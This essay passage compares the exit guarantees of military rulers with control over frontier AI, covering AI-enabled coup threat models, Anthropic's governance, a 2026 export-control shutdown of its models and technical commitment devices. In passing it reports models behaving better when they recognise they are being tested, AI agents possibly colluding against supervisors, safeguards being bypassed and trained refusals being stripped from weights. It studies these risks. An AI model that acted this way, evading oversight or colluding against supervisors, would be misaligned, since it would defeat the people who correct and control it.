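The evidence is strongest for personalist rulers who have already committed large-scale atrocities. Escribà-Folch and Wright find that trials have an effect only in personalist regimes, and Krcmaric finds that exile has declined only among leaders who have committed such atrocities. Nobody has tested the two conditions together on a large sample, but the logic is the same in both studies, since such a ruler has no party or army to protect him at home and can no longer rely on a host abroad. Even for these rulers, the threat of prosecution is one consideration among several. Taylor and Assad both left when they were about to lose everything, and Jammeh left when foreign troops arrived.

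The effect is much harder to find in dictatorships run by an officer corps or a party, where there is little statistical evidence that prosecutions in neighbouring countries make regimes stay in power longer. Most of the negotiated exits described so far involved dictatorships of this kind, including those in Chile, Brazil and Uruguay, where the generals still had the army's support when they left.

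## Is control over AI systems like a military's command autonomy?

The generals who left office in Chile, Brazil and Uruguay could bargain because soldiers still obeyed them, but they also depended on those soldiers. Troops could hang back, as Argentina's did when Alfonsín ordered them to put down the 1987 revolt, and commanders could refuse to cooperate, as the heads of Brazil's army and air force say they did in 2022. A ruler who needed nobody's cooperation would have much less reason to negotiate an exit.

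*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could produce such rulers. Even a dictator now relies on soldiers, officials and workers, and their reluctance to carry out illegal orders has been a crucial check on power. If AI systems could do their jobs and answered to one person, that check would disappear. The systems might be openly loyal to the head of an institution or secretly loyal to someone else. A few people might also keep the most capable systems for themselves.

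The argument depends on AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategic planning, and on robots that can replace soldiers. In April 2025 Davidson and his co-authors described this as far beyond existing systems but plausible within five or ten years. They think the danger would be greatest if one project were well ahead of the rest. They concede that AI systems will not obey leaders unconditionally by default, since there will be pressure to make them follow the law. Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the evidence consists of reasoning about what AI will be able to do and the long record of coups that failed or never began because soldiers would not take part.

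The worry is about *AI-controlling elites*, the few people in companies or governments who can direct the most capable AI systems. Stepan's list of prerogatives and its successors describe a similar kind of power in armies, but no study appears to apply them to AI. The comparison below is therefore an inference, and someone who knows either field better might draw it differently.

The comparison covers only part of what departing generals ask for. Company founders who hold special voting shares got them lawfully, and a lawful share structure is not a dictatorship. They also have no crimes for an amnesty to cover. The institutional arrangements may be comparable: who chooses the people in command, who sees the money, who investigates misconduct and who can say no.

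### Who chooses the people in command

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, is a well-documented case because it had to publish its arrangements before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock, and *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains them in more detail.

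| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | At most 49.9% of ordinary votes | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | One share, held by a company the seven founders own | 50.1% of ordinary votes | No |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
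| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, together roughly a tenth of the company, which brings their total to at least about 55 percent of ordinary votes. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, but they would keep the Class F share. In this respect they resemble generals, who command an army without owning it. The justification is similar too. Chile's constitution made the armed forces guarantors of the institutional order, and the filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

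Anthropic's public shareholders cannot dismiss its leaders, much as Chile's president could not dismiss a commander. But the trust can, at least on paper, because it picks most of the board, and a board can normally replace a chief executive. Four of the trust's five seats are filled, by a global-health executive, the head of a national-security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trustees choose their own successors.

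The trust's majority was weaker in practice just before the listing. Four of the board's seven seats belonged to the trust, but one of the four was empty in early October. If the trust's three directors had opposed the other three, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have broken the tie. Similarly, Chile's civilians could at best tie with the commanders on the National Security Council.

Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The agreement governing the trust is not public, so outsiders cannot easily judge how secure its position is.

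The trust's share has no expiry date, but the founders' control can end, because their share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the board will then split into three groups with three-year terms, an arrangement companies once commonly used to slow hostile takeovers.

These arrangements are not very unusual, but the product the votes control is. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

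### Who sets and sees the budget

Computing power is an AI company's closest equivalent to a defence budget. It determines how capable the company's models can become and how many copies it can run. Outsiders can see Anthropic's spending more easily than Chile's Congress could see how the army used its copper money. In *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) found $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure in Anthropic's filing. Mowshowitz puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

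Anthropic also depends on outside financing. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Broadcom, which supplies the company with computing equipment and offers it financing, bought about $1 billion of its stock. Google bought about $10 billion, which reduced the further financing Anthropic could request from it, subject to conditions, from $20 billion to $10 billion. The Chilean army, by contrast, received its copper money by statute, regardless of Codelco's opinion of it. A company whose suppliers are also its creditors and shareholders has to keep several powerful firms reasonably happy.

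But the total bill doesn't show what the computers are doing. Forethought expects senior people in AI projects to have a large say in how computing power is divided, and warns that they could direct more of it to their own work. In April 2025 its researchers noted that developers did not have to disclose publicly what their unreleased models could do. California has since required large developers to send the state summaries of the risks they find in internal use, but these fall short of showing an elected body who is using the strongest systems and for what.

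### Who investigates misconduct

The comparison is weakest on legal protection. Chile's officers could count on military courts for decades, while AI companies have no courts of their own. Prosecutors can charge their executives, and customers and shareholders can sue the companies.

In October, the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board had two members, both of whom the trust had appointed to the board. The company also uses an exemption from stock-exchange rules to let its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister, sit on the nominations and governance committee. Employees can raise concerns that a model is unsafe, but management makes the final decision, according to Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a political economist who studies constitutions.

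The most consequential investigation of the year was by an outside tester, reportedly Amazon, which found a way around the safeguards on one of Anthropic's models in June. The government heard about it. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

### Who holds a veto

On the evening of Friday 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. He says this was the first time export controls had been used to restrict access to an AI model.

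The two sides disagree about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the flaw could have made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other companies' public models could also find.

The legal basis was doubtful. The argument in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* depends on whether a person who types a question into a model and reads the answer has received an export. The user never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Under Commerce's own 2016 rule, briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a "release" of technology. The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners of every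 nationality. Rozenshtein adds that the House had thought it necessary in January to pass a bill extending export controls to remote access.

A lawsuit challenged the order on 23 June, but the dispute ended before any court settled the question. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards, the government lifted the controls, and customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the ban was hard to sustain while similar capabilities remained available elsewhere.

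### Which looks more like a reserved domain?

Anthropic's share structure gives its founders something like command autonomy, but only against other shareholders. It keeps public shareholders out of the company's decisions, but it is not a reserved domain because it doesn't protect the company from the state. Chile's army put troops in the street when the government pursued an officer or a general's son, whereas Anthropic took its best products off the market the same night it received a letter it thought unjustified.

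The government's new power over AI models is a little closer to a reserved domain, though it isn't one either, since appointees of an elected president exercise it. But Congress and the public can see very little of it. The June order was a confidential letter, which became public only because Bloomberg published it. The administration has since set up a framework for reviewing new models, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, noted in October that it was still unpublished, so nobody outside could say which models it covered. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI*, classified tests by the National Security Agency determine which models are covered.

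Similar secrecy protected the Chilean army's copper funds for years. Congress could end the American secrecy with an ordinary law, which would not have been enough to remove the officers' seats in Myanmar's parliament. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process, and the Atlantic Council wants it to write each agency's role into law, with a civilian centre in charge of evaluations. Reformers would need a majority and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto.

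The June order also did not cover the activity that worries Forethought most, because it left both models with Anthropic and its wording did not stop American employees from using them. The government could keep a model from customers without deciding who inside the company could direct it. A legislature would find it just as hard to supervise an official who had exclusive use of a powerful model inside the government.

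### Where the analogy fails

Many military guarantees have ended because the people in the army grew older. Chile's junior officers saw little reason to risk their careers for Contreras. AI systems need not retire, and their owners can copy them. Forethought's researchers estimate that if AI became as efficient as the human brain by 2030, one project could run between one and ten billion copies, each working about five times as many hours as a person. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, but no army could grow that way. If the people in charge could give each new generation of systems the same loyalties as the last, they would not have to win it over, as an army must with its cadets.

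This affects how long a guarantee would last. In the earlier hypothetical example, the promise fails in the fourteenth year because the army's threat weakens by 10 percent a year. If the threat came from systems that never weakened, the promise would never fail. That would suit the people it protected, but nobody could gradually weaken it the way Chileans weakened theirs.

The opposite could also happen, because models go out of date. If rivals improved so fast that the old systems' relative strength halved every year, the promise in that example would fail in the third year. Which outcome is more likely depends on whether the group still has the computing power and staff to build new models. If it has only copies of old ones, its position could decline faster than a general's.

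An AI system could also refuse an order. In its published constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to resist illegitimate concentrations of power, including by Anthropic itself. However, the company that trains a model can retrain it, with much more success than generals have when they try to shape their soldiers' beliefs.

For now the companies rely on people as well, and engineers can leave or talk to journalists or regulators. This check may weaken because, in Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Forethought's researchers think that once AI replaces human researchers, a few executives could direct the work without others knowing.

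Above all, a company has no troops. Courts can fine it, rivals can take its customers, and suppliers can stop shipping to it. In June, Anthropic behaved like a firm with a great deal to lose from defying the state.

### Do a company's promises bind it?

The Free Systems essay argues that promises by AI companies are binding only if the companies would suffer for breaking them. Its main example comes from Douglass North and Barry Weingast. Before 1688, English kings often changed the terms of their loans, so wary lenders charged high interest. After 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change taxes or loan terms, Parliament funded the state, and a king who broke the bargain risked losing his throne. Both sides now had reasons to keep it. The essay's counterexample is Frederick the Great of Prussia, who believed in religious tolerance and opposed torture, but no institution bound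 his successors to his views.

The essay calls Anthropic's constitution for Claude "enlightened absolutism, written down" because the company writes, interprets and enforces it and can change it at will. It makes the same criticism of OpenAI and Google, which can also rewrite their own published principles.

One objection is that companies have never needed constitutions, because boards, shareholders, regulators, lawsuits and competitors already restrain even drug makers and nuclear operators, whose mistakes can also be catastrophic. Another is that a company that restricts itself will lose to one that does not. The essay answers that a developer far enough ahead could outmanoeuvre its regulators and rivals, so the constraints have to be in place before the capability arrives. It suggests addressing competition through conditional promises, with each company agreeing to accept outside review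 if the others do.

If a company would gain 10 by quietly dropping a safety promise, and outsiders would notice one time in five, then by a rough calculation the penalty has to be above 50 to deter it. If more capable AI doubled the gain and halved the chance of anyone noticing, the penalty would have to be above 200. Existing law may be adequate for the first case but far too weak for the second.

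The events of 2026 mostly support the reply for released products. A government stopped two models in hours, a supplier apparently reported the flaw, and competition then helped bring the models back. Investors have been less of a check. Seventeenth-century lenders charged the Crown more when they could not restrain it, but Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales after telling buyers that their votes would generally not affect any outcome. The buyers may have trusted the founders or securities law, or expected the price to rise.

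Outside enforcement makes some difference. OpenAI made an agreement with state attorneys general in October 2025, and a critic told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if the company asked them to modify it before selling shares. That would resemble the erosion of armies' guarantees. Still, OpenAI would have to ask, whereas Anthropic can revise Claude's constitution without asking anyone.

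As a first step, the essay proposes an outside board of five to seven members with guaranteed access to safety evaluations and internal deliberations. The board could delay any deployment by 90 days if its members voted to or employees petitioned for it. Such a board would be harder to ignore than a written principle. It would address Forethought's main worry only if "deployment" included models that a company uses only internally.

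## What could be promised to people who give up control of AI, and could technology enforce it?

An outside board could limit the people who control the most capable AI systems but would leave them in charge. To give up control altogether, they would need an exit guarantee from whoever received the systems, and receiving them would make that party far stronger. Nobody has negotiated such an exit. Most research on binding promises about AI concerns states, so applying it to *AI-controlling elites* (company founders or officials who direct a government's models) takes some inference.

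### What they could lose, and what others could offer

| What they might fear | Possible promise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Losing their wealth | Compensation at an agreed price | A later government can tax it back |
| Lawsuits or charges over past decisions | Immunity for acts they disclose before the handover | Courts may reinterpret it |
| Retaliation, including false charges | Money and a home abroad, in a third party's hands | The host may give in to pressure |
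| Misuse of the systems they built | A vote on a few named uses, which expires | It can block changes that the public needs |

Compensation suits people who own shares. An official who controls a government's AI systems has no shares to sell, so he could get only a pension or another post. Money may not be the main concern even for founders. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth, so they might care more about what the next people in charge do with the models.

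The international rules against amnesties would rarely affect company founders, but founders could still face claims over harm done by their AI models. A narrow immunity would exclude fraud, violence and anything done after the handover. Like South Africa's conditional amnesty, it would cover only what the founders had disclosed. The state would also have to compensate people who lost the right to sue, or they would bear the losses themselves.

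A deposit abroad can make a ruler more willing to leave, even if it doesn't make the promise more reliable, because it leaves the ruler better off if the promise is broken. In the earlier invented example, a betrayed exit is worth −40 and the promise must be at least 80 percent likely to hold. If a foreign bank holds enough money to make a betrayed exit worth 10, the promise needs to be only 60 percent likely to hold. But relying on a host country is risky, as Nigeria showed when it surrendered Charles Taylor after giving him asylum.

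The vote is the riskiest promise because it lets the former controllers keep some of the power they are supposed to give up. It could, for example, require their consent before anyone uses the models for domestic surveillance but give them no say over budgets, appointments or investigations of themselves.

### Why the stronger side struggles to bind itself

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A government that took over a company's AI systems and promised to leave the founders alone would face a similar difficulty. One obstacle is what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem: penalties that look heavy today may look trivial to a party that AI has made much richer and stronger. Another is the "type shift" problem, in which the people in charge or their intentions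 may change, so even a sincere promise is weak evidence of later behaviour.

Spending money to prove good faith does not solve either problem, because a government that planned to break its word would be willing to spend it too. Public vows put a government's reputation at risk, but this deters it from breaking them only if its reputation is worth more to it than what it would gain. In Patell and Guest's model, the loss from breaking the promise must be at least as large as the gain from dominance.

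This is the same comparison as in the earlier example, where the government gains a fixed 5 from a breach and loses 20. If the gain grew by 20 percent a year while the loss stayed at 20, the promise would fail in the eighth year. So even a penalty that never weakens is not enough if the party it restrains keeps getting stronger.

Patell and Guest prefer arrangements in which the stronger side puts up something valuable and gets it back if it complies. For example, a country could keep many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the country broke the agreement. If the arrangement had an end date, though, a patient government could wait until then to break its promises. They also discuss automatic punishments, such as cutting power to important data centres when a monitoring system detects a violation, but a false alarm could be disastrous.

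Patell and Guest's more modest measures include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow, appointing people with a record of restraint, and giving Congress more oversight. None would be enough alone, but they think several together might be, as long as the other side isn't certain it will be attacked. The same would be true of founders, who in the example need to be only 80 percent sure.

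### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build AI agents that obey their instructions except when that would violate a named treaty. It suggests that states could use such agents to make nearly irrevocable promises to share the benefits of AI or protect investors. An AI agent built only to be loyal would lack the reasons some officials have to refuse illegal orders, such as fear of prosecution. If agents ran the tax office and the police, a binding text could make them refuse to seize a founder's deposit or fabricate a case against him.

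Before acting, the agent would look for treaty provisions that the action might breach and work out their plausible readings. If the text was unclear, it could consult other law or the rulings of an arbitration body. It would then estimate the chance of a breach and refuse to act if the risk was above an agreed level.

Current models can do much of the legal reading. AI-written briefs entered anonymously in the 2025 Jessup competition, an international law contest for students, got average to superior scores, though judges found their substantive analysis weaker than their organisation. It is less certain that models reach decisions through the reasoning they write down. In one set of experiments, models correctly described how lawyers identify customary international law, then reached their answers without using that method. Models may also behave better when they recognise that they are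 being tested.

These agents are still only a proposal, which covers agents that states deploy but not private ones. A settlement with company founders would more likely be a domestic law or a contract. It would also have to bind every relevant agent, or a government could give a forbidden task to another department's unbound agent.

A more basic problem is that anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply remove the refusals its developer trained into it, as Patell and Guest note. So a government's promise to be bound by its own AI gives little assurance unless outsiders can check which model the government is running and stop it from switching to another.

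### Hardware that proves which program is running

*Attestation* is meant to provide that check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a version for Nvidia's H100 chip. The manufacturer fuses keys into the chip, which starts only if its firmware has a valid signature. The chip then issues a signed report of what it has loaded, and an outsider can compare that report with the program both sides approved.

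Protected computing environments are already sold commercially, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that running a model in one reduces its speed by less than 7 percent. But they are not yet available everywhere they would matter. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google and Amazon sell them but do not offer them through their main services for running AI models.

Outsiders also have to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's earlier protected environments. Ansari reported in April that the H100's protection did not yet work across many chips at once, though the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands. He thinks the hardware that treaties need most would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. If work had started that month, the hardware would be widespread enough between late 2031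 and 2034.

Other methods do not rely on a chip maker. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares several. Zero-knowledge proofs let anyone confirm that a computation ran correctly without seeing the private data, but they take a lot of computation. Alternatively, several providers can run the same computation and refer disagreements to a referee, which works if at least one provider is honest. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes checking, from outside the chips, the data that enters and leaves a computing cluster.

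None of this rules out the possibility that another system exists. Model weights are easy to copy, so the public would need to know that the founders had not kept a copy, and the founders would need to know that the government had no second, unrestricted model. Verifying this might require tracking most of a country's large computing facilities.

Ansari argues that governance hardware needs to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspections do, rather than prevent it. This may suit states, which can retaliate when they detect a violation. People who have given up all their power cannot retaliate, so evidence of a breach helps them only if someone else is willing to act on it.

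### Keys that several parties hold

Control can also be split so that nobody can use a system alone. In *threshold signing*, a group divides a cryptographic key among its members, and a set number of them must take part to produce a valid signature. Nobody reassembles the whole key. Companies that look after digital currency already use threshold signing, according to *Crypto x AI*.

Former controllers could be given a veto that expires. Suppose that five parties hold one key each, that any sensitive use of a model requires four keys, and that the former controllers hold two. Together they can block such a use but cannot authorise one. If one of their keys passes to somebody else after ten years, the remaining key is not enough to block anything, and the veto ends without a parliamentary vote to repeal it.

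For AI, however, this is still only a design. Ansari calls shared control of training runs "speculative" and finds no prototype. Nobody has settled who should hold the keys or what happens when a holder doesn't respond. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a related idea, in which chips encrypt a model's weights during training and nobody can release the model until an oversight body or a group of parties grants a key. The developer's researchers could still train and test the model, so this would not prevent misuse inside the organisation.

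Cryptography doesn't protect the people who hold the keys. In 2021 Myanmar's soldiers arrested the president whose signature they needed, and an ally of the army signed in his place. A government could also build a model that needs no keys, or steal a model's weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that securing weights against the most capable states could take many years.

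### Programs that read each other's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 each and two who defect get 1 each, but a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up with 1. If the players instead submit programs that can read each other, both can submit one that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Both then get 3, and a player who switches to a different program gets at most 1 because the other's program defects.

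A more flexible program cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. Researchers have shown that two such programs cooperate with each other if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) put this theory into a form that a computer can check. They count company bylaws and constitutions among the devices that could make such commitments.

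Such programs are attractive for an exit because they allow a simultaneous exchange, in which one program releases the keys to the AI only if it can establish that the other will release the money. They are less useful in the decades that follow, because the founders no longer have anything to withhold. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies a variation that might suit an immunity deal. Its programs reveal private information only to a program already committed to using it in an agreed way, so an executive could admit misconduct without handing evidence to a prosecutor who then withdrew the offer. The paper described such abilities as out of reach for the systems that existed at the time.

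Reading code reliably is difficult. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), the best entrants in a 2013 tournament ignored their opponents' programs because analysing them was so fragile. Language models do better. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), the best models correctly predicted more than 85 percent of the time whether a program would keep cooperating with a cooperative opponent over ten rounds. Those were short programs for a simple game, and an error rate above one in ten would be alarming in a deal over the most capable AI. Duclaux and colleagues add that more transparency led to more cooperation in their experiments, which could also help AI agents collude against the people supervising them.

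*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes the design closest to practical use. An AI agent works inside a sealed environment, the Airlock, and must formally prove that each action respects the contract before the action can run. In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent may commit at most 2,000 euros of a family's money. It collects a 300-euro deposit by proving that it has booked the hotels and obtained the visa, and the family cannot withhold the payment. A handover contract could pay founders the same way once they proved they had transferred control.

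Ciliberto and colleagues have published working code, but only for one agent under one contract. Their guarantee depends on attestation and on descriptions of the outside world that someone has to vouch for, and it cannot correct a contract whose terms are wrong. Where a clause requires judgement, the parties choose an expert in advance, which can be an AI model with a fixed prompt, and accept its verdict as true.

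### Institutions that AI would run

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) considers a future in which AI can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. It suggests that parties who disagree could then solve commitment problems by designing AI systems to represent a compromise between them and giving those systems the military power to enforce it.

Such an institution could keep many copies of its original AI. In a new situation, it could start fresh copies whose values had had no chance to drift, brief them in different ways and take a majority vote. Finnveden and his co-authors think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift this way. They argue that it could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

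This kind of AI enforcement does not exist. It requires AI that reliably pursues the goals people give it, which Finnveden and his co-authors say nobody yet knows how to build. The parties would also have to make the enforcer too powerful for any of them to overcome, and trust that they had specified its goals correctly.

### A Chilean veto that never weakened

In the earlier example, the loss from breaking the promise falls below the gain of 5 in the fourteenth year. By 2026, thirty-six years after Chile's handover, the loss would be about 0.45. An enforcer that kept the loss at 20 would have made the promise permanent, as long as the gain did not grow.

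If such an enforcer had kept Chile's nine appointed Senate seats voting as their first holders did in 1990, reformers would have faced nine certain votes against them. They would have needed 29 of the 38 elected senators to amend the constitution, so ten elected opponents could have blocked any amendment. If only two lists won seats, the reformers would have had to win both seats in ten of the 19 two-member districts, and Aylwin's coalition did so in three.

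The right gave up the appointed seats in 2005, once its opponents had begun to fill them. It would have had much less reason to give up nine permanently loyal votes, though Pinochet's disgrace might have persuaded it anyway. Those votes would also have applied to Supreme Court appointments once the Senate gained a say in them, so they might have slowed the rulings that left the amnesty with little effect. Chileans born on the day of the handover are now 36, and they would be living under a veto that nobody their age had ever had a chance to accept or reject.

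An AI that interpreted the law exactly as its drafters intended might also have saved Chile's amnesty. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* compares an AI-enforced constitution to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they had meant, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court. Chile's judges got around the 1978 amnesty decree by treating unsolved kidnappings as continuing crimes. If consulted in 2004, the decree's drafters would surely have said that they meant to cover the kidnappers. Settling new cases by the original intention would therefore have closed the loophole that finally got the families into court.

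### Should anyone build a guarantee that cannot erode?

The best argument for a durable guarantee is that the alternative may be worse. Forethought points out that death has always limited entrenched power, but people ruled by someone whose AI systems never aged might have no end to wait for. Ending such rule would be worth granting a few founders or officials permanent wealth and safety. Finnveden and his co-authors add that some stability may be worth having, for example to protect basic rights, and that an institution could stay open to change by democratic vote.

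But a promise does not have to be permanent to provide most of the benefit. A fifty-year-old founder mainly needs protection for about forty years. For a promise to have an 80 percent chance of lasting that long, its risk of failing must stay below about 0.56 percent a year, which is demanding but much easier than lasting forever. A promise with a fixed end date would also be safer than one for life, since Forethought expects that advanced AI could greatly lengthen human lives.

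Permanence also makes an unjust bargain harder to correct. The people with the most dangerous systems could demand the best terms, and nobody born later could revise them. Holders of permanent protection might use it to try to regain control, as Yemen's Saleh did after parliament gave him immunity. An agreement could end the protection if they tried, but someone would have to judge whether they had. If the government were the judge, the people protected would fear a false accusation. A preselected AI model might be more neutral, but nobody could reverse its mistakes.

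An enforcer strong enough to overrule a government would be a new ruler that nobody could remove. Patell and Guest warn that designing AI systems to pass fixed rules on to their successors would suppress the ability to correct them, which many researchers consider necessary for safety. They also warn that the same technique could preserve malicious rules.

These objections are strongest against permanent votes and vetoes, which give their holders power over everyone else. They are much weaker against a pension, a home abroad or immunity for a disclosed list of past acts, since a later generation could honour these promises without giving up the right to govern itself. Existing tools, such as foreign deposits and proof-checked payments, also come closest to enforcing these promises.
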